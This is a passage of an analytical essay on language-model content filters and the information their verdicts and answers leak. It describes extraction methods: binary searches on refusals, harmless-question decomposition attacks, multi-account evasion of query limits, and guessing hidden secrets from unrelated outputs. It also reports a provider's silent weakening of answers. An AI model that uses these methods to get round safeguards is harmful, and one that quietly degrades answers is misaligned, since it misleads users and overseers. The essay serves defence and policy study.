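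*Mirage* (2026) applies uniform timing to another leak. Providers store part of the computation for one request and reuse it when another request starts with the same text. The second reply then comes faster, which reveals that someone has sent that text before. *Mirage* proposes to keep reusing the computation but delay the reply until it takes as long as it would have without reuse. The provider still does less computation, but the user no longer gets a faster reply.

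How well query limits work depends on how much each query reveals. If one of 1,000 products is secret, a customer who asks about 20 of them individually has a 2% chance of finding it. Asking each time whether the secret product is in one half of the remaining list would identify it in only ten questions. With a limit of five questions a day, the customer could narrow the list to about 31 products on the first day and identify the right one on the second. The same limit would prevent someone caring for a relative on a dozen medicines from asking about them all in one day.

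Query limits are more useful against slow leaks than fast ones. At 1,000 queries a day, extracting one of the keys in the simulated GPT-Neo system would take about 340 days, though an attacker with many accounts could do it sooner. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) reports that five queries can show whether a private database contains a given document, though that attack reads full answers instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

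Reviewing all of an account's messages together can catch a search that looks innocent one message at a time. UK AISI says the automated search it studied is hard to stop within a single exchange but triggers many flags overall, and it recommends monitoring in batches. The pharmacy might spot a customer who asks the same question about hundreds of products, but it might also suspect a nurse who is checking the medicines of everyone in a care home. Extending the review to all accounts would catch people who use several. However, if the system automatically rejects queries that resemble earlier ones, it creates the leak that Debenedetti and colleagues found. They suggest waiting for a random number of similar queries before rejecting one, but did not test this defense.

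Random errors are expensive for what they achieve. If each verdict is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, finding one item among *n* takes roughly

$$\frac{\log_2 n}{1-h(p)}$$

questions, a result that Dagan and colleagues credit to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. For 1,000 products, making 10% of verdicts wrong raises the number from about 10 to 19, and making 25% wrong raises it to 53. At 10%, the filter would already block a tenth of harmless requests that it should allow and pass a tenth of the harmful ones that it should stop. Only at 50% does the search become impossible, and by then the filter is tossing a coin.

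Decoys work better because asking again doesn't remove them. The pharmacy could pick nine other products at random and have the filter always block questions about them too. A customer could find all ten blocked products but would still have only a one in ten chance of guessing which one is under recall. About 3.3 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 10) remain however many questions the customer asks, unless a clue comes from somewhere else. But customers who take the other nine products get no answer about milk.

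The pharmacy can avoid most of these problems by keeping the recall out of the filter's rules. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for language-model agents, distinguishes defences that remove a secret from the model's input from those that only put markers around it. By its measure, markers don't reduce the leak at all while the secret is still in the text. The pharmacy's filter could instead use a rule that doesn't name 417, such as blocking any draft reply that announces a recall missing from the public list. As long as the main model has no information about the recall either, a question about milk gets the same verdict for all 1,000 products, so the verdict reveals nothing.

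This works because the assistant can answer questions about milk without information about the recall. But a filter against weapons advice must include what counts as dangerous, and one that blocks memorised text needs that text, or some record of it, to compare with the reply. Operators of those filters have to rely on the other defences and accept some leakage.

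## Can harmless answers give away protected information?

A filter can judge every message correctly and still fail to protect information, because harmless answers can reveal it when combined. For example, a customer who never asks the pharmacy's assistant about recalls might learn from two ordinary answers that product 417 came off the shelves on Monday and that the shop is giving refunds for it without a receipt. Neither fact is secret, but together they suggest a recall.

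An answer can also leak a secret that has nothing to do with the question. If the pharmacy tells its assistant never to mention product 417, 417 will never appear when customers ask for a few product suggestions. Someone who collected enough of these lists could notice that 417 is missing. Keeping the recall out of the assistant's instructions would again prevent this, but a customer could still combine the facts about stock and refunds, which the assistant needs for its job.

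### Measuring what an observer learns

Tests of filters usually check whether any single reply breaks the rules. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measured how far a set of replies moves an observer towards a forbidden answer. Let $p_{\text{before}}$ be the probability that the observer gives to the correct answer before seeing the replies, and $p_{\text{after}}$ the probability afterwards. Their measure, impermissible information leakage, is

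$$p_{\text{after}} \times \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

With natural logarithms, an observer whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.9 × ln 9 = 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but scores only 0.009 × ln 9 = 0.02, because the observer still thinks the correct answer is almost certainly wrong. The logarithm alone would give both cases 2.20. A rise from 0.9 to 0.99 scores 0.09, because the replies added little to what the observer already believed.

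Because the score is multiplied by the final belief, early progress adds little to it. A customer who narrows 1,000 products down to 111 raises their belief in the right one only from 0.001 to 0.009. Measured in bits, that is about a third of the way to the secret, and a few more questions would reveal it.

### Harmless-looking questions compared with a jailbreak

To test the idea, Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public set meant as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They kept only the questions that Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, flagged as unsafe, which left 35 on biology and 64 on chemistry. A smaller model tried to learn the answers from a larger main model, either by asking harmless-looking questions or by using a standard automated jailbreak method. Llama Guard 3 checked both the requests to the main model and its replies. The table shows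 the average leakage.

| Questioning model | Subject | Harmless-looking questions | Jailbreak method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

If these figures use natural logarithms, an observer who starts out 25% confident in the right answer would score 0.95 by becoming about 81% confident, and 0.43 by becoming about 55% confident. The harmless-looking questions leaked more in all four comparisons, though the gap for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance. They also set off the filters less often. With Mistral on biology, the filters fired an average of 0.34 times per attempt, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak.

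The models date from 2024 and the biology set was small. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, reported a larger test with four main models and 744 questions, some on cybersecurity. The harmless-looking questions again worked best. They still worked on a main model that the researchers had trained to forget hazardous material, although that training had cut the model's own score on WMDP's biology questions from 82% to 44%.

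Neither test shows that anyone could have learned to do something dangerous this way. Experts had not considered the WMDP questions explicitly dangerous, and the researchers selected the ones that guard models flagged anyway. Some of what leaked may therefore be information that a filter blocks only as a safety margin. Picking the right option out of four is also much easier than carrying out a task in a laboratory. And the approach often failed when the answer was a fact that nobody could work out from simpler ones.

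The results are still a problem for any operator who wants to keep information from people. A filter that checks one message at a time can enforce a rule about what each reply may contain, but it can't account for what the person already knows or has learned from earlier replies.

### A limit on leakage and what it costs

Glukhov and colleagues also describe what a guarantee against this kind of leak would require. The operator chooses a small number ε, and the system must keep the expected leakage from any one reply at or below it. This has to hold for every question, and for every observer in a set that the operator specifies. After *k* questions, the total expected leakage is then at most

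$$k\varepsilon + D$$

where *D* allows for connections between the replies. *D* is zero if the replies are related only through the protected answer itself. With ε = 0.05, ten questions could then leak at most 0.5.

One way to meet the limit is to send an empty reply some of the time. If the most revealing reply would leak *L* on average, the system sends the real reply with probability

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L},\ 1\right)$$

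and an empty one otherwise. For *L* = 1 and ε = 0.05, *t* is 0.05, so 19 replies in 20 are empty. Honest users lose just as much, because the system keeps only a fraction *t* of its usefulness wherever the operator applies this defence. They could keep asking and would get an answer after 20 attempts on average. So would the observer, which is why every attempt has to count towards *k*.

If only questions that come close to the secret got empty replies, an empty reply would itself be a clue, like the refusals that let a customer find the recalled product.

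Other defences that meet the limit have a cost too. Glukhov and colleagues prove that under any of them, an honest user can learn at most

$$\varepsilon + H + R$$

from one reply. Here *H* is how unsure someone would still be about the honest user's question if they already had the answer to the forbidden one. *R* is how much the reply tells the observer about conclusions that the operator permits. The limit applies for whichever forbidden question and observer make the sum smallest.

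For the customer who asks about milk, *H* is large because knowing about a recall doesn't determine whether milk is safe, so the formula allows a full answer. But suppose a nurse treating an overdose asks what dose of a medicine is fatal, and the operator wants to keep that same fact from a poisoner. *H* is then zero, and the nurse can learn little more than ε unless the observer also learns something permitted from the reply.

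The result therefore mainly affects honest users who need the same information as an attacker, while others may not notice any loss. An operator can avoid this loss by giving up the guarantee and accepting some leakage, as every operator that answers dual-use questions already does in practice.

### Prior beliefs and query limits

To set *L*, the operator must assume something about what observers already believe. Suppose a customer and a supplier get the same reply, which multiplies the odds that 417 is the recalled product by nine. The customer's probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.009, and the leakage is 0.02. The supplier has already narrowed it down to two products, so their probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the leakage is 0.53. An operator who plans for the supplier will withhold far more from everyone, but one who plans for the customer can't guarantee that the limit holds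 for the supplier.

In principle, the operator should set *L* to the worst case over all questions and all plausible observers. Nobody can check them all for a language model that accepts any text, so the operator would have to estimate *L*. The guarantee can only be as good as that estimate, which a new model or a leaked document could make out of date.

The operator also has to limit the number of questions. Kaneko and Baldwin use a standard result from information theory to work out the minimum that an attack needs. To identify one of *K* equally likely secrets with an error rate of at most *e*, when each reply leaks *I* bits, an observer needs at least

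$$\frac{(1-e)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

queries. For 1,000 products, a 5% error rate and a leak of 0.01 bits per reply, that is about 847. A limit of 100 questions per customer would seem to be enough, but nine people who share their answers, or one person with nine accounts, could ask 900.

A limit of 100 would also have made no difference in the 2024 experiment, where each attempt typically took six exchanges with the main model.

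More recent work confirms that separate accounts are a serious difficulty. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) concludes that a provider can't provide strong protection while rarely refusing honest users unless it has an extra safeguard, such as a reliable way to link accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) compared requests across accounts and caught split-up misuse about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, though the advantage shrank as ordinary traffic grew.

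### Secret numbers in unrelated answers

The other kind of leak doesn't require any useful facts in the replies. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI a random number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then made ordinary requests and trained a small language model, the guesser, to work out the number from the answers.

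The guesser recovered two-digit numbers every time from the answers of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also recovered 82% of four-digit numbers from Opus 4.6, where a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. That rate fell to 44% without follow-up requests based on earlier replies. The guesser also recovered 44% of four-digit numbers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but follow-up requests did not improve that rate.

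For two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the guesser never beat chance on numbers of four or eight digits. But it identified a single secret digit 99% of the time for Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% of the time for GPT-5.4 nano, compared with 10% by chance.

These are best-case results for the observer. For each model and secret length, the researchers report whichever request and guessing method worked best, and the best requests were mostly for random numbers. Open-ended writing revealed almost nothing about the longer secrets. The two-digit test was also fairly easy because every number in it had appeared in the guesser's training. In practice, an observer could train a guesser on all 100 possible values of a two-digit secret, but not on every possible value of a long one.

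The researchers also tried 178 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, this time with a one-digit secret. They deleted every digit from the replies in case a model had written the secret down. A guesser that used only the meaning of the remaining text still identified Opus 4.6's digit 61% of the time. For GPT-5.4, reply length was a better clue than meaning, and guesses based on it were right 41% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the secrets as a check, the guessers did no better than chance. All six models in this test leaked something, though there were only 80 test cases.

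An output filter would not catch this leak, since the secret never appears in the text. The pharmacy's filter could delete every mention of product 417 and still let through answers that differ slightly because of that product.

### How avoiding a secret reveals it

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the models leak because they avoid the protected number. If a model has no secret and picks two-digit numbers at random, 47 will come up about once in 100. If its instructions tell it to protect 47, the number may hardly appear at all. The researchers measure this avoidance as

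$$1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{P(\text{chance})}$$

where $P(\text{secret})$ is how often the model writes the protected number and $P(\text{chance})$ is how often a random choice would produce it. Opus 4.6 scored 0.63, so it wrote the protected number only 37% as often as chance would.

Models that avoided the number more also tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the leaky models and the resistant ones. Avoidance can't fully explain the leaks, because Opus 4.6 avoided the number less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more.

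Better support comes from a test in which the instructions also contained other numbers of the same length that the model didn't have to protect. The guesser could still recover the protected number from several models, but did no better than chance on the unprotected numbers. This suggests that the instruction to protect a number contributes to the leak, and that having the number in the context may not be enough.

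### Long and short confidentiality instructions

If avoidance causes the leak, a more forceful instruction could make it worse. The researchers tested this with secret two-digit numbers and several wordings of the instruction. The long version was a formal policy listing everything the model must not do with the number. The short version only stated the number and told the model to keep it private. In the last version, the number was one line in a file of personal notes marked confidential. The table shows how often the guesser got each digit right, where chance is 0.1.

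| Model | Long policy | Standard instruction | Short instruction | Personal notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.643 | 0.433 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.618 | 0.420 | 0.170 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.231 | 0.241 | 0.071 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.256 | 0.113 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.695 | 0.656 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.040 |

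Opus 4.6 leaked far more under the long policy (0.643 per digit) than under the short instruction (0.054). GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about as much under every wording, so shortening the instructions would not reduce its leakage.

The figures are rough because each test used only ten secret numbers. The researchers also trained the guesser only on answers given under the standard instruction, so it may have missed clues that appear only under the short one. However, Opus 4.6 also nearly stopped avoiding the secret number under the casual wordings, which suggests that the drop was at least partly real.

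A separate experiment shows that removing the secrecy instruction altogether would not stop leaks. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word and asked for a short story. Another model then read two stories and tried to pick the one written by a model given a particular word. None of the stories contained the word, but for five of the seven models the reader chose correctly 64 to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model given the word "violin", for example, described an old stringed instrument.

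The researchers also tried stating the word without asking the models to keep it secret. Four of the five models in that test leaked it almost every time, and telling them not to reveal it reduced the reader's success by at least 20 percentage points. The instruction made no difference for Opus 4.6.

Under a stronger instruction to avoid anything associated with the word, six of the seven models wrote so far away from it that the reader usually picked the wrong story. One model with the secret word "patience" wrote about a man smashing plates and driving too fast. A reader who knew about this habit could reverse their guesses. But the stronger instruction made the word itself much harder to name. With 20 tries per story, the guessing models named it in 2 of 210 stories, down from 45.

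The two studies are consistent. A model with a word in its instructions tends to write about related things unless told not to, so some instruction to avoid them helps hide the word. A random number doesn't influence the topic in the same way, so the main clue is the model's avoidance of the number. In both cases, emphatic instructions can create another clue.

### Clues about a user's memories

Fairoze and colleagues also studied a more everyday kind of secret. Some assistants store facts about their users, called memories, and add them to the context of later conversations. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 routine writing tasks along with different selections of one invented user's memories, then trained a guesser to tell which memories the model had seen.

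The guesser detected 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 32% of those that were not. A language model that only looked for memories stated in the text detected 8% and wrongly reported 2%. When adjusted to the same false-alarm rate, the guesser detected 14%.

In one case, the model wrote an email explaining changes in the user's productivity at work. The guesser correctly inferred that the model had also seen a memory about two books on adoption, which the email never mentioned. The test covered only one user profile, and the guesser could detect the memory but not read it. Still, the test shows that the leak is not limited to random numbers.

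### A filter that answers and holds secret rules

These results add to the case against letting a filter with secret rules answer harmless questions. The filter would write every answer with the rules in its context, so even an answer about milk could leak information about them. OpenAI's tests of its labelling models as chatbots had already raised doubts about using filters this way.

If the filter only labels the question and passes it on, the main model can write the answer without seeing the rules, so the wording can't depend on them. An observer can then learn only from the verdict. A small set of prepared replies is also fairly safe, because a choice among four replies reveals at most two bits of information.

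An operator who lets the filter answer can reduce the risk by using a small model and keeping the answers short. Holtzman and West found no detectable leak in Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, but a large one at 70 billion. Guard models are often that small, though small models are more likely to get facts wrong. One-line jokes also revealed nothing about the secret word, partly because some models told the same joke whatever the word was. An answer like "Yes, milk is fine" leaves about as little room for variation.

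These experiments tested numbers, single words and a user's memories, not filter rules, which may run to several pages and cover many subjects. Guessing the number also relied on knowing which model had written the answers and how many digits the secret had. An observer who doesn't know what kind of rule to look for would find this harder. But a rule about a subject might affect answers on that subject more than a random number would.

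The closest evidence on written instructions comes from *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024), which describes reconstructing hidden prompts, including system prompts, from replies to normal questions. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) continues that work but assumes the observer has full access to the underlying model. Neither paper covers a filter that answers some questions and labels the rest.

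The pharmacy's secret is one of 1,000 possible products, which makes it more like the secrets in the experiments than most filter rules are. A filter that contained the secret and answered questions might leak it in the same way, although an assistant that answers only questions about medicines would refuse requests for random numbers. The pharmacy could test for leaks by giving copies of the filter different recalled products, asking each copy the same harmless questions, and checking whether a guesser can match the answers to the products. A high score would be a clear warning, but a low score would be weaker evidence that the filter is safe, because a better guesser might still succeed.

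## Should users be told that a filter has acted?

Every notice that a filter has acted gives an observer another verdict to learn from, so an operator worried about leakage has a reason to withhold these notices. In June 2026 Anthropic tried withholding them for a small share of Claude Fable 5's traffic. It abandoned the approach within two days and publicly explained both decisions.

### Two days in June

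Anthropic's June 9 launch announcement for Fable 5 listed only the filters that hand requests to Opus 4.8. These filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. Anthropic promised of these handoffs that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs." Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) named the same subjects on launch day.

Another safeguard appeared only in the 319-page system card. It covered requests about developing leading language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Anthropic wrote that the system would weaken Fable's own answers to these requests without telling the user, rather than hand them to another model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

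Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up rival developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but those terms do little to stop the developers most willing to break them.

The passage spread quickly. Willison (2026) credits Jonathon Ready with pointing it out. Goldman reports that the critics included safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage". Developers had complained earlier in the year that unannounced changes had made Claude Code worse, and this added to the criticism.

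On June 10, Anthropic told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and programmers who called Fable directly would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11, and the new description drops the 0.03% estimate without replacing it.

Anthropic kept the restriction. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the company also defended it on national security grounds, arguing that foreign adversaries could use Claude to get more out of their own chips. Willison (2026) welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction too. Much of the anger was about the restriction, so no notice could have settled it.

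### Why a hidden filter can be narrower

In a post that thezvi quotes, Anthropic said it had wanted to release Fable quickly and safely. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company launch sooner with very few false positives.

If users can see which requests a filter flags, someone with bad intentions can reword a request until it just passes. The operator then needs a wider safety margin than if the filter's decisions were hidden, and so has to flag more harmless requests.

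When Anthropic switched to visible safeguards, it warned that they are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved the filters. The reductions in false positives it later announced were for biology and cybersecurity, so they don't show how many extra requests about AI development the visible filter flags.

thezvi agrees that this was the real logic and still thinks the decision was a bad one. He guesses that a visible filter might fire ten times as often. In a million requests, that would mean 3,000 labelled answers from Opus instead of 300 secretly weakened ones from Fable. But if the secret version made people doubt the answers to 3% of requests, it would cast suspicion on 30,000. These figures are illustrations, not measurements. They do show what Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% left out, which is the effect on people whose answers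 the filter never touched.

### Errors that nobody can report

A user who sees a notice can complain about it. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it also told users how to report a mistaken flag, through a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down in the app, or an appeal form for programmers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post published the day after the launch, argues that such complaints had made Anthropic's earlier filters more accurate, and that silence would remove this information and much of the pressure to improve.

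The objection is sound. The operator's staff can still check a hidden filter by reading a sample of what it flagged, but they see only the conversation. The user knows what the work was for, which matters most in the borderline cases where a filter makes most of its mistakes.

Comments on the post give two examples of how a notice helps users. One person asked Fable to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper and got Opus instead. Opus's work was good enough that they would not have known about the switch without the notice. Another person asked an ordinary debugging question, which the filter flagged as hacking. They opened a new chat, explained what had happened and got a useful answer from Fable. The second case also supports Anthropic's original worry, since users with harmful aims could also use the notice as a cue to try again.

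### When every poor answer is suspect

Language models give poor answers for many reasons. Once users know that a company sometimes weakens answers on purpose, they have another explanation for each one. How reasonable the suspicion is depends on who they are. Suppose the system weakens a share *a* of someone's requests, that all the weakened answers are poor, and that a share *g* of the others are poor anyway. The chance that a given poor answer was deliberate is

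$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)g}$$

If *g* is 5% and *a* is the overall 0.03%, the chance that a poor answer was deliberate is about 0.6%, so a typical user would be wrong to suspect anything. But Anthropic expected the weakened answers to be concentrated in a few organisations. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the weakened answers, the system would weaken 30% of the answers they received, and about 90% of their poor answers would be deliberate. AI developers probably use Claude much more than average, which would lower the 30% figure. Even if the system weakened only 3% of their answers, the chance would be 38%.

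The suspicion would therefore have been well founded for a few organisations, despite the low average. The others couldn't tell which group they were in.

The doubt extends to test results. A commenter on the post pointed out that if outsiders measured a lower score than Anthropic had published, the company could say the safeguard had been triggered. When the fallback is visible, testers can at least separate Fable's answers from Opus's, as several did in June.

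### Researchers who can't tell whether they are affected

Anthropic said the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding work, and its examples all came from industrial model building. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that no clear line separates that work from other AI research, including safety research. Within a day of the launch, its author had talked to many friends in safety research. Almost none could tell whether the safeguard covered their projects, and they were very hesitant to use Fable at all.

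These are one person's friends in the first 24 hours, and some may have relaxed later. But any researcher who stayed away lost the whole benefit of the stronger model, even if the filter would never have flagged their work. With a notice, a wrong flag would only have meant getting Opus instead of Fable on a few requests. Clearer examples would have reassured some people, but only a notice, or a credible promise of one, could have reassured those whose work was close to what the filter flags.

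### Scope that grows unnoticed

A hidden filter can also expand without outsiders knowing. Users might notice that the model had got worse at some kind of task, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was a wider filter or an ordinary fault. Nothing suggests that Anthropic planned such an expansion, and the safeguard didn't last long enough to show whether one would happen. Staff would know about any expansion and might object or go to the press, but outsiders would depend entirely on them to find out. When fallbacks are visible, outsiders can count them, which is how independent testers found out in June how broad the biology filter was.

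In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, also questions Anthropic's motive. He asks why the company didn't use the visible restrictions it already had for other dangerous subjects. The inconsistency made the safeguard look to him like protection for the company's market position. He later praised the quick reversal but added that it "does not fully address the trust that has been broken".

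thezvi offers a partial defence. Every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects, he points out, and users don't see that either. The comparison is fair as far as it goes. But training changes the model for everybody, so anyone who tests it meets the same limits. A silent intervention gives some people a different model under the same name, and a test by one customer then says little about what another customer is getting.

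### Can anyone recognise a weakened answer?

The best argument for not telling users is that they may not notice a weakened answer if they have never seen the full one. A refusal is unmistakable, and an automated search for jailbreaks can use it as a signal, but an answer that is only somewhat weakened is much harder to score.

Commenters on the post disagreed about how much protection this gives. One expected a foreign laboratory to learn to recognise weakened answers within hours. Another doubted that a group with no access to the full model would find it so easy, and suggested a case in which Fable is brilliant only some of the time and the safeguard stops it from being brilliant. A visible notice tells a user after one answer that the filter has acted, but if the full model gives an outstanding answer one time in five, a single ordinary answer is only weak evidence of filtering. A user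 would need 14 ordinary answers in a row before the chance of such a run from the full model fell below 5% (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044).

Not telling users that a filter has acted slows an attacker down but won't stop a patient one. The extra requests may help the operator spot the attacker. Honest users are worse off, because someone who asks once and moves on has no series of answers to compare. The people most likely to notice a hidden intervention are those who test the system systematically, including the people it is meant to stop.

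Not telling users also works only where good answers vary a lot. If the pharmacy's assistant answers "Yes, you can take it with milk" for most products and "It is best to ask a pharmacist" only for product 417, users can tell that 417 is filtered as easily as they could from a refusal. Open-ended research questions have no standard answer to compare with, so a weakened answer is easier to hide and harder for an honest researcher to detect.

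### Why not use silence against hackers?

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why, if hidden changes resist jailbreaks better, Anthropic used visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could do more immediate damage. With a hidden change, a model asked to find flaws in someone's software could pretend to try but report only trivial ones.

Anthropic's public explanation of the reversal doesn't address this, but several answers are plausible. The simplest is that visible filters were quicker to deploy for dangerous subjects, because the company had run them there for years and could extend them. The company says it chose a silent filter for AI development because a robust visible one would have taken longer.

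Not telling users would also have been riskier in cybersecurity and biology. A hospital's security team that got a deliberately weak review might conclude that its software was safe. The filters in these fields were also much broader, so hidden errors could have misled many people. Falling back to Opus also limits flagged users to what Opus can do, which Anthropic has measured. It is harder to be sure that an altered Fable has lost a dangerous ability.

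In some hacking tasks, users would soon discover the filter anyway, because they can test whether an attack program works. Whichever of these reasons mattered most, Anthropic did not rely on silence where a failure could be catastrophic. It also withdrew the safeguard before anyone could learn how well it worked, so this is poor evidence that silence works.

### Announcing a policy and telling the person

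Anthropic publicly disclosed the policy's existence, its subject, its general methods and an estimate of how often they would apply. This was a general notice, which tells everyone that a policy exists, whereas an individual notice tells a particular person that the filter has acted on their request.

A general notice lets customers decide whether to use a product and lets critics argue with the policy. The protests of June 10 were possible only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard. One commenter noted that the company could have said nothing, and another replied that a leak would then have hurt its reputation far more. But users can't tell from a general notice whether the answer in front of them is the model's best. On its own, the notice may make things worse by giving everyone a reason for doubt that they can't resolve.

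Where the general notice appears also matters, because someone who read only the launch announcement would have found a list of filtered subjects and a promise of notification, and could reasonably have taken the list as complete. Anthropic could have mentioned the hidden safeguard there without weakening security, since the system card was already public.

Notifying a user each time the filter acts removes their doubt but reveals how the filter judged that request. An operator could instead tell customers once a month how many of their requests it had altered, without saying which. This would reveal much less about the filter's boundary, and most customers would learn that the number was zero. But it would come too late for someone who had already relied on a weakened answer. An operator could also give immediate notices only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. *Thoughts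 on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes a version of this idea from Fable's reply when the author asked it about the policy. This option would help established laboratories more than students or independent researchers.

The table compares the main responses to a harmless request that a filter has wrongly flagged.

| Response | Honesty | Usefulness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The user knows there is no answer, though perhaps not why | None, but the user knows to look elsewhere | The verdict, every time |
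| Fallback with a notice | The user knows that a different model answered | Often nearly as good on easy questions, worse on hard ones | The verdict, and the subject if the notice names it |
| Silent intervention | The user takes a weakened answer for the model's best | Anything from nearly full help to a misleading answer | Less per answer if good answers vary, but it adds up |

Not telling users that the filter has acted is better only in the last column, and only under the condition given there. Falling back to a weaker model and telling the user is at least as useful as refusing and leaks about as much, so it is the better choice wherever the weaker model's answer is safe.

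### How people react to refusals

Operators who decide to tell users that a filter has acted must also choose how to word the message. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which people found brief denials more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than replies that gave information or pointed them elsewhere. Larger studies have since tested how much a better reply can help.

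In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people online, who rated 3,840 replies in total. Each participant read a neutral-sounding request and a motive for making it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people with. The participant then saw one of five kinds of reply: a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, a "partial compliance" that gave only general information, or a full answer. They immediately rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration.

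Participants liked full answers best, whether the motive was harmless or malicious. Partial compliance came next, and cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a bare refusal. The motive made almost no difference to reactions, which depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant expected.

The definition of partial compliance affects how encouraging this result is for operators. Zheng and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague or incomplete answer, with no statement that anything is missing, which creates "an illusion of compliance". That is close to what Anthropic's hidden safeguard was meant to do. Participants rated each reply straight after receiving it, so the study measured how people feel about a vague answer, not how they feel when they learn that it was vague on purpose. The protests in June suggest that the second reaction can be very different,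 although the protesters were mostly specialists with work at stake, and the participants were acting out scripted motives.

An operator could keep much of the benefit without misleading users by giving the general answer and saying that it leaves out details. Zheng and colleagues did not test this. Their closest comparison, an open refusal with an offer of related information, did worse than the vague answer, so some of the goodwill may depend on users not knowing that details were withheld.

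Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of repeated refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They assigned 599 people to five groups, and each person rated 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health and law. One group saw no refusals, and the other four saw either few or many, with or without a reason. The remaining replies were a mix of correct answers and false ones that the researchers had prepared.

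People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. Even with reasons, the group that saw few refusals was slightly less satisfied overall than the group that saw none. People also gave a system no credit for caution when it refused, since they did not rate its other answers as more accurate.

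These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not safety, and a user may react differently to a hint that their question looks dangerous. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of AI that turns down requests from creative writers, provides a smaller piece of evidence. One participant wanted "a reasonable reason" for any refusal, to make it more acceptable.

The experiment by Nahar and colleagues bears on Anthropic's choice in two ways. If people prefer a false answer to none, satisfaction scores will tend to favour silent intervention whether or not it serves the user, so an operator shouldn't use them to decide whether to tell users that a filter has acted. And if reasons help only when refusals are rare, the extra false positives that Anthropic warns about would also make a visible filter's explanations less useful.

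Both studies suggest that the pharmacy should replace "Sorry, I can't help with that", the kind of reply people like least, with "I can't answer some questions about our products, but a pharmacist can, on this number". The second reply tells the customer that the assistant is withholding an answer and where to get one about milk. If the assistant uses the same words for every block, it reveals no more than it would with the bare refusal.

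## How much of a filter's rules should be public?

An operator can disclose as little as the fact that a filter exists or as much as the numbers inside the classifier. Unlike a notice to one customer that the filter acted on one message, published rules are available to everyone, including people who have not asked anything yet, and the operator can't take them back.

| What the operator publishes | What honest users gain | What someone probing the filter gains |
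|---|---|---|
| That a filter exists | They know that a refusal may be a filter's mistake | Almost nothing, since one refusal would show it |
| The topics it covers | They can choose another tool before starting work | A few saved test questions |
| The written policy | They can tell a mistaken block from an intended one, and argue with the rule | The purposes that the policy accepts, which they can pretend to have |
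| Worked examples | They can see how the rule treats cases like theirs | A rough idea of where the boundary lies |
| The classifier's full instructions | Little for most people, but researchers can compare them with the policy | Exact definitions and exceptions, and any dangerous facts in them |
| The threshold | Almost nothing | Little, unless they can also see scores |
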